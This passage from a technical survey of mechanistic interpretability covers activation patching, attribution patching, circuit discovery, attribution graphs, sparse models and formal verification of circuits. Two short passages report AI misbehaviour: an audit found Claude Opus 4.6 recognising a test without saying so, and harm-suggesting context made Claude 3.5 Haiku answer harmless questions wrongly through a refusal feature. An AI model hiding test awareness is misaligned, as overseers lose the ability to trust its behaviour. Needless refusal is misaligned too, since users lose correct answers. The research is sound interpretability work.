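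Restoring a single MLP layer had a negligible effect in most of the 2022 experiments, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time. "Around layer 17" therefore describes ten layers acting together. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring layers together with restoring the same layers singly and adding up the effects. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring a window may keep noisy information from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may complete a computation that none of them can do alone. In either case, a sharp peak from restoring a window is weaker evidence for the role of any particular layer than it appears.

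Measuring recovery by probability exaggerates some gains and hides others. If "French" and "English" are the only possible answers, raising the score of "French" from 6 points behind "English" to 3 points behind lifts its probability from 0.2 percent to 4.7 percent. Another 3 points lift it to 50 percent, a gain about ten times as large. The usual alternative is the logit difference, which is the gap between the two scores. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda found that the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Probability can also miss components that push against the right answer, because if corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to nearly zero, such a component has little room to lower it further.

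Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. The reverse test puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the answer needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't recover it because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. So restoring can miss components that only work together, and corrupting can miss components that have a substitute.

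Restoring heads and removing them can produce very different rankings in practice. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked attention heads both ways. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the task with John and Mary, when the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. One name mover in GPT-2 small ranked first of 144 heads by restoring and twelfth by removing. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58 points, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29.

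### Faster estimates from gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every activation tested. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing them all would take 2.7 billion runs (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate. If $a$ is an activation in one run, $a'$ is its value in the other run, and $M$ is the measure of the answer, the estimated effect of swapping them is

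$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the measure changes when the activation changes slightly. Two forward runs produce all the activations and one backward pass produces all the gradients, so the whole map takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs.

The linear estimate fails when the effect of a small change does not predict the effect of a large one. For example, an attention weight might follow an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When its input is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Lowering the input to −6 takes the weight almost to zero, but the linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of saturation makes the estimate miss many important activations. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate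 only for the computation that follows.

They also found errors when a neuron's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the measure directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the estimate puts the subtracted amount at 0.99, an error of 10 percent, the total comes out as 0.01 and the neuron looks ten times less important than it is. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time disturbs the cancellation and exposes such neurons.

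These problems are especially serious for facts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five most influential components in each case, as a share of the range of true effects. On the task with two names it was between 15 and 22 percent. On factual recall it was between 42 and 69 percent, in models of up to 9 billion weights. They traced most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers, and so added the next term of the Taylor series, which includes that response:

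$$\hat{\Delta}_{2} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac12\,(a'-a)^{\top} H\,(a'-a)$$

Here $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $M$. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying this correction in five small steps cut the error from 19.8 to 3.5 percent on the names task, but only from 53.2 to 48.7 percent on factual recall. Zhang and Wang corrupted the factual prompts by replacing one early token with a random one, which is a cruder change than swapping a name and may have made these cases harder.

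*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead measures a few components exactly. This removes much of the error because a few components account for most of it, and it provides a correction for the rest because each component's error is similar from prompt to prompt. For the Darrieux sentence, it would be sensible to use gradients only to list candidate components, then patch each of them exactly. That protects against false positives, but it misses any component whose effect is wrongly estimated to be near zero.

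### How exact patching can mislead

A restored run combines clean and corrupted values that would probably never occur together in ordinary text. The answer might return because this unnatural mixture activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested for this by planting such pathways in four models of up to 7 billion weights. The planted units were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and could activate only when an intervention pushed activations out of their usual range. Switching the units off then showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

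A common safeguard is to check that patched activations resemble natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions in Gemma 3 changed the direction of the activations very little and their length by no more than about 10 percent. But Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations did not reveal which successes relied on planted pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing in all four models. Holding later neurons within their natural ranges worked much better, except when the planted pathway showed up only as an unusual combination of normal values.

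In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the share reached about 30 percent for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen had trained that intervention to succeed while avoiding the directions the model normally uses, so it was far more likely than simple copying to work through an unusual pathway. These results are fairly reassuring about patching between two ordinary prompts, but less so about the 2022 procedure, because Liu and Chen did not test corruption by noise.

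When later layers compensate for a removed component, the component looks less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Restoring a component can instead make it look more important than it is. If two components can each supply "French", both may get high scores, but the model may still answer "French" after an editor changes only one of them.

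Some effects appear only when several parts change together. Suppose that "French" trails "English" by 2 points in the corrupted run, that restoring A alone or B alone leaves it 2 points behind, and that restoring both puts it 3 points ahead. Every test of a single component gives zero. The missing quantity is the interaction:

$$I = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0 = 3 - (-2) - (-2) + (-2) = 5$$

Here $Y_0$ is the lead with nothing restored, and the other subscripts show which components were restored. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that such interactions can reverse a group's effect. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit for the names task lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 points, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was removed.

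In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much remains unknown in an idealised case when researchers change only one component at a time. In this case, the answer's score is a degree-three polynomial in the outputs of five components, and the connections between the components are linear. The polynomial has 56 coefficients, but these tests can determine only 16 independent combinations of them. The other 40 independent combinations, 71 percent of the total, remain unknown however many such tests researchers run.

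An interaction can be small even when the uncertainty about it is large. Kadu and colleagues tested the missing combinations for pairs of S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. In the median case, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a typical case was 17.4 percent. However, they held the name mover's output fixed, which excludes the main way S-inhibition heads are thought to influence it.

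### What a high score establishes

An indirect effect of 0.30 means that, for this sentence and this corruption, restoring the activation alone brought back more than half of the lost probability. It does not show that the weights at that layer store the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects what the head copied. Similarly, the running sum at "Darrieux" could score highly at layer 15 because of a computation at layer 5. The freezing experiment narrows down the source of the effect, but only editing can show whether a high score marks a good place to edit.

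A low score is weaker evidence still. The component may be useless, or it may need a partner that is still corrupted.

Scores also depend on the prompts and interventions used to compute them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this limit explicit by treating each reported score as an average over a stated population of tests. The Darrieux sentence may not follow the average pattern across 1,000 facts, so anyone editing that fact should trace the sentence and its rephrasings directly.

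Even a strong and repeatable trace might not reflect a stored fact about Darrieux. The model could be predicting "French" from the first name "Danielle", much as it seems to have relied on the title "Madame". Adding noise to the whole name cannot distinguish these possibilities. Replacing Darrieux with an English-speaking Danielle would help, because both runs would then share the first name, and any recovery would have to come from the rest of the name.

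## Explaining one output as a circuit of parts or features

Causal tracing might show that restoring the activations at "Darrieux" in the middle layers brings back "French", but it doesn't show what those activations represent or how later layers turn them into a word. A circuit should explain both. It is a subset of the model's components and connections that together produce the behaviour.

### Removing connections one at a time

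To find a circuit, researchers first represent the model as a graph in which each attention head and each MLP layer is a node. Every component reads the running sum, so an edge connects it to each component that has already written to that sum. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,500 edges. The researchers then choose a behaviour they can score, such as putting "French" ahead of "English", and a contrasting input, such as the same sentence about an English-speaking Danielle.

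ACDC, an automated method from 2023, works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from the contrasting input, a form of activation patching, and measures how much the output probabilities change. If they change by less than a set threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit. Faster methods score all the edges at once with gradients, or train an on-off switch for each edge while penalising the number left on.

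Because ACDC deletes edges permanently, the circuit it finds depends on the order in which it tests them. Suppose two heads can each supply "French" and the model needs only one. If ACDC starts with the first head, deleting it changes nothing, so ACDC removes it and must then keep the second. If ACDC starts with the second head, it keeps the first instead. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 with the John and Mary task, shuffling the order of the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

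A circuit's score also depends on how strictly researchers test it. The strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a common looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reports that the looser test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a good score may come from testing a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

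Even a circuit that passes may not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, accuracy on a task fell about as much when another task's circuit was switched off as when its own was. Circuits of single neurons were more specific, but much less consistent within a task. Altering whole components to change the language a model gives for Darrieux would probably disrupt much of its other behavior.

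### Replacing neurons with readable features

Attribution graphs use smaller units than heads and layers. A sparse autoencoder can list the features present in an activation, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer computed them. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

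$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the running sum at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and feature activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

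Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, which made the test fairly hard.

To study one prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at their original values. They also fix the rescaling of the running sum. The output now matches the original exactly, but only by construction, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is the same. The benefit is that the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

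$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2.0. A "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. If an error node contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.0, and an analyst can explain every contribution except the error node's.

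The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then promote "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the word "Austin". Direct connections also run from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside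 the two-step route.

The researchers tested this account on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from an equivalent prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

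The swap is the most convincing of these tests, since it predicts a particular new answer. Agreement between features is weaker evidence, because the intervention method guarantees some of it in the earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied mostly on the model's output. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring anything, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

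The Darrieux sentence is closer to one that Ameisen and colleagues graphed for the 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In their graph, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another runs from Jordan's name and promotes basketball in particular. Suppressing either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path. If Darrieux's graph had the same two kinds of path, an editor would want to change the one from her name and leave alone the one that makes the model answer with a language.

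### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features rather than error nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be traced through features all the way from the prompt to the output. Before pruning, one example graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

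The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. The graphs omit inactive features too, although a model can produce an answer because a feature was suppressed.

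A replacement model can also use fewer steps than the original. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged path is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the concept over several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model, the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Predictions were much worse many layers after the change.

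### Work since the 2025 graphs

Some later work has begun to fill the gap in explaining attention. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when a preceding sentence suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. They found that features for detecting harm combined with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. This explanation covers a whole set of prompts and identifies a feature that someone repairing the model could change.

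Outside Anthropic, most work has been on smaller models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public tools for drawing attribution graphs of open models with about 1 to 4 billion weights. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label and group features. The results were useful, but the test covered only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignored where features are in the network and how they influence one another.

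Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through MLP neurons, without a transcoder, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons carried out separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes such circuits easier to read.

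Lindsey gives several reasons for Anthropic's move away from decomposing whole models, including recent incidents that call for investigating why a model acted as it did, and newer models' ability to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. One alternative is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from that text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. They show what an activation contains but not which components produced it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so researchers have to confirm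 the descriptions with other methods.

### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

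They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, fixing every other node at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same prediction error. One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or channel for reading or writing. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

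An explanation is most useful for repair when it lets people predict failures on new inputs, as a circuit for closing brackets did. The model with this circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, rather than by keeping a stack of open brackets. Two open brackets among 10 tokens would give 0.2, but two among 50 would give only 0.04, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

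Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps translating between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a four-layer sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to print the other kind of quotation mark.

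*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights. It succeeded for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Doing the same for dense models would greatly help with repairs.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different circuits can explain the same output equally well. Take XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two ways to compute it are

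$$(x \text{ or } y)\ \text{and not}\ (x \text{ and } y), \qquad (x \text{ and not } y)\ \text{or}\ (y \text{ and not } x)$$

Different combinations of logic gates can compute XOR, giving the same outputs for all four possible inputs but using different intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that worked perfectly on their own, each with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

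These networks are tiny, and training them on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so a language model might have fewer. But Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit for the names task, then for a second while penalising reuse of the first one's edges. Both circuits got every example right, though they shared only 96 edges out of 1,158 in one and 1,289 in the other. Two random sets of those sizes would share about half as many.

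Two circuits with no components in common can each be enough to produce the same output. Suppose four components add 3, 2, 2 and 1 points to the right name's score, and the model outputs that name if the score reaches 4. The components adding 3 and 1 form one working circuit, and the two adding 2 form another. With thousands of edges, there are far more such combinations.

The scoring rule made this easier because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the other one. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that can require the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every word. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 percent of their combined edges under the easier goal and 34 percent under the stricter one. Chen and colleagues suspect the extra agreement comes from edges irrelevant to the task. Someone editing the model might still prefer the stricter goal if they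 have to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits may carry out the same computation. They studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked different, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token-frequency groups kept at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

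Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since 11 edges common to many of their circuits were enough to get more than 90 percent of the names task right. But when they split the task into its two sentence patterns, they found good circuits for each that avoided the three most important of those edges, so even edges that many circuits share may not be necessary.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging for a well-known fact like Darrieux's language. However, setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with values from other inputs.

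Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. But if someone edits the model based on one explanation, a circuit that the explanation missed could still produce "French".

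### Wrong labels and other prompts

A feature's label is a guess by a person or a language model about what the feature does. Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check these guesses completely. Ameisen and colleagues computed each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled several features. One that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had looked like a feature for results ending in 5, because the two are hard to tell apart in the sample texts. The researchers suspect that mistakes are more common in vaguer areas, such as the many kinds of refusal.

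Interventions offer some protection against wrong labels, because they test what a feature does regardless of its name. When the model was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98 without changing the tens digit. But an intervention on one prompt can't show whether the label is accurate on other prompts. A feature that an editor calls "French speaker" might respond only to French film stars. Changing it to correct an answer about one actress would then fail on some rephrasings of the question and alter the model's answers about other actresses.

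A graph for one prompt may not apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features in larger transcoders were even more specific. Grouping related features by hand helps, but it makes graphs harder to compare, since different members of a group may be active on each prompt.

The transcoder's weights don't depend on the prompt, so in principle they could give a more general map. Such a map worked well for addition once Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Across all topics, many of the strongest connections have no effect because they link features that are never active together. For the Darrieux fact, an editor would have to compare graphs from several rephrasings of the prompt to see which features recur.

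## Proving that an explanation matches the model

A circuit that matches the model's answers on 500 test prompts may still give a different answer on the next one. Only a proof can rule that out, and the proof has to compare the two networks over a whole set of inputs at once.

### Running the model and the circuit together

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to prove that an explanation matches the model. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of a bad output, a verifier either finds an allowed input that produces the bad output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Its main tool is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on each neuron's value across all the allowed inputs. For example, if an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that doubles it and subtracts 1 must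 lie between −0.2 and 0.2. When the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

Verifiers normally examine one network. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full model and the circuit into a single larger network, with one shared input and two sets of outputs. In the circuit's half, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. They ask the verifier for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. If there is none, they have proved that

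$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model's output, $f_C$ is the circuit's, and $Z$ is the region of inputs, for example every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 0.01 in each pixel.

The shared input is important because separate limits on the two scores can overstate the gap between them. In an invented example, the model's score lies between 4 and 9 over the region, and the circuit's lies between 4.2 and 9.1. These limits alone allow a gap of 5.1, even if the two scores never differ by more than 0.2 on the same image. In the joint network, the verifier can bound the gap itself.

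A second kind of query varies the values that replace the components outside the circuit, since a circuit that works with one set of values may fail with another. Hadad and colleagues run the circuit on a fixed input $x$ and set every component outside the circuit to the value it takes when the full model runs on another input $z$. The verifier then checks that, for every $z$ in the region, the circuit's output stays close to the full model's output on $x$.

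### Four meanings of "smallest"

The full model always agrees with itself, so a proof of agreement says little unless the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "smallest" with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The network combines all six nodes by XOR ($\oplus$), so equal values cancel in pairs and the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

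| Kind of circuit | Example | Why it qualifies | What could still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | all six nodes | removing $v_1$ breaks it | $v_6$, which does nothing |
| Locally minimal | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | removing any one node breaks it | $v_2$ and $v_3$ together |
| Subset-minimal | $v_2, v_4$ | no smaller circuit inside it works | nothing, but $v_1$ alone is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | $v_1$ | no working circuit has fewer nodes | nothing |

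The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit consists of nodes $v_1$ to $v_5$. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. The full network better illustrates the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality.

Stricter definitions of a minimal circuit take more checks. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 checks, while a single pass that tries to delete each component takes 72. Repeating the pass until no component can be deleted guarantees a locally minimal circuit but may take thousands of checks. In the toy network, this method deletes $v_6$ and then stops at five nodes because it can't delete any other single node, although one node is enough.

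The search gets stuck because adding a node can break a working circuit. For example, $v_1$ works alone, but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together do not. If adding nodes never broke a working circuit, a component that the search could not delete from a larger circuit would also be necessary in any smaller one, and a single pass would give a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that this holds under two conditions. First, the circuit has to match the model for all inputs in a region and all replacement values from a region at least as large. Second, any mixture of activations from different inputs must also occur on some single input. Real networks can easily violate the second condition. If two neurons both copy $x_1$, for example, mixing activations from different inputs can give them different values, but no single input can.

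When adding components never breaks a working circuit, researchers can also look for the smallest one. Suppose that replacing component 4 breaks the agreement, and so does replacing components 2 and 7 together. Every working circuit must then contain component 4 and at least one of the other two, so it has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues collected such groups of up to three components and calculated the smallest set that includes at least one component from each group. Some of the circuits they had already found were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists. Like the circuit search itself, this calculation is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it.

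### Results on small vision networks

These experiments use only tiny image-processing networks. The largest has 72 components, compared with about 37,000 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model. A component is a neuron in the digit network and a convolutional filter, which detects one pattern anywhere in the image, in the others.

Hadad and colleagues ran the same deletion procedure with two kinds of check. One compared the circuit with the model on sample images, and the other used the verifier. They then tested how many of the circuits found with the sampling check agreed with the model throughout the region.

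| Images | Size of sampling-based circuit | Share that agreed throughout | Size of verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits agreed in every case, as the method requires, and were only slightly larger. Sampling took less than half a second. In the tests with varying replacement values, between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed. But for the photograph network, 31 percent of these tests timed out, and Hadad and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

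"Agreement" is also a weak requirement, because the main test compares only the score of the correct class. A circuit can pass and still choose a different class. For traffic signs, the score could differ by up to 5 points, enough to multiply a class's odds by about 150. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of the sampling-based circuits passed.

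A guarantee that covers a wider range of inputs also requires a larger circuit, which explains less. When the pixels of the digit images could vary five times as much, the verified circuits grew from about 16 neurons to about 29, which is most of the network.

Language models raise another problem, because text does not vary continuously. A small region around the token vectors of "Danielle Darrieux" contains slightly distorted versions of her name, but probably no rephrasing of the question about her mother tongue. So a proof that a circuit works throughout the region would not show that it works on the rephrasings.

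### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

For a small enough model, a proof can cover every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The average across the models was 99.92 percent.

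That proof doesn't require an explanation of the model, but its length grows very quickly with the number of possible inputs. Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding the model could shorten the proof. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to. A 40 therefore gets about twelve times as much attention as a 38 in the same sequence.

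The researchers first split the model into its separate paths and proved that it gets a sequence right whenever it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three distinct numbers. This cut the computation by a factor of about four million and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. The shortest proofs, which also relied on the explanation of the attention head, needed about one-sixteenth as much computation as this first proof but guaranteed only about 70 percent accuracy at best.

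The guarantee drops because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The proof therefore tests the explanation, since a short proof can guarantee high accuracy only if the omitted parts make little difference. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the simplified account of attention was closer to the real weights, although the relationship was loose.

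Worst-case assumptions are a serious problem when errors pass through several steps. The attention pattern depends on a product of several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, useful guarantees would be hard to prove for models with dozens of layers.

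### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Another option is to change the model until a proof becomes feasible. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for circuits that close quotations and brackets. The proofs use an SMT solver, a program that either proves a logical or arithmetic claim or returns a counterexample. Somani asks it to check four properties:

- *Functional equivalence:* on every listed input, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
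- *Invariance:* changing irrelevant parts of the text does not change the choice.
- *Edge necessity:* for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one input on which deleting it changes the choice.
- *Robustness:* small changes to the final running sum do not change the choice.

The "choice" is only between two tokens, such as a single and a double quotation mark. The proof ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

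For robustness, Somani calculates a certified radius, the largest disturbance for which the proved claim still holds. If the circuit chooses token $y$ over token $t$, the radius is

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_y - \ell_t}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is $y$'s lead over $t$ in points. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights. If the lead is 3 points and the differences add up to 150, the radius is 0.02, so shifting every coordinate of the running sum by less than 0.02 can't reverse the choice.

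In a model with about 8,000 weights, circuits for both tasks had all four properties on all 128 possible inputs. Somani then took a model the size of GPT-2 small and replaced its attention and activation functions with ones that are easier to express in a solver. Further training made it possible to remove the 25 steps that rescale the running sum, with very little increase in prediction error.

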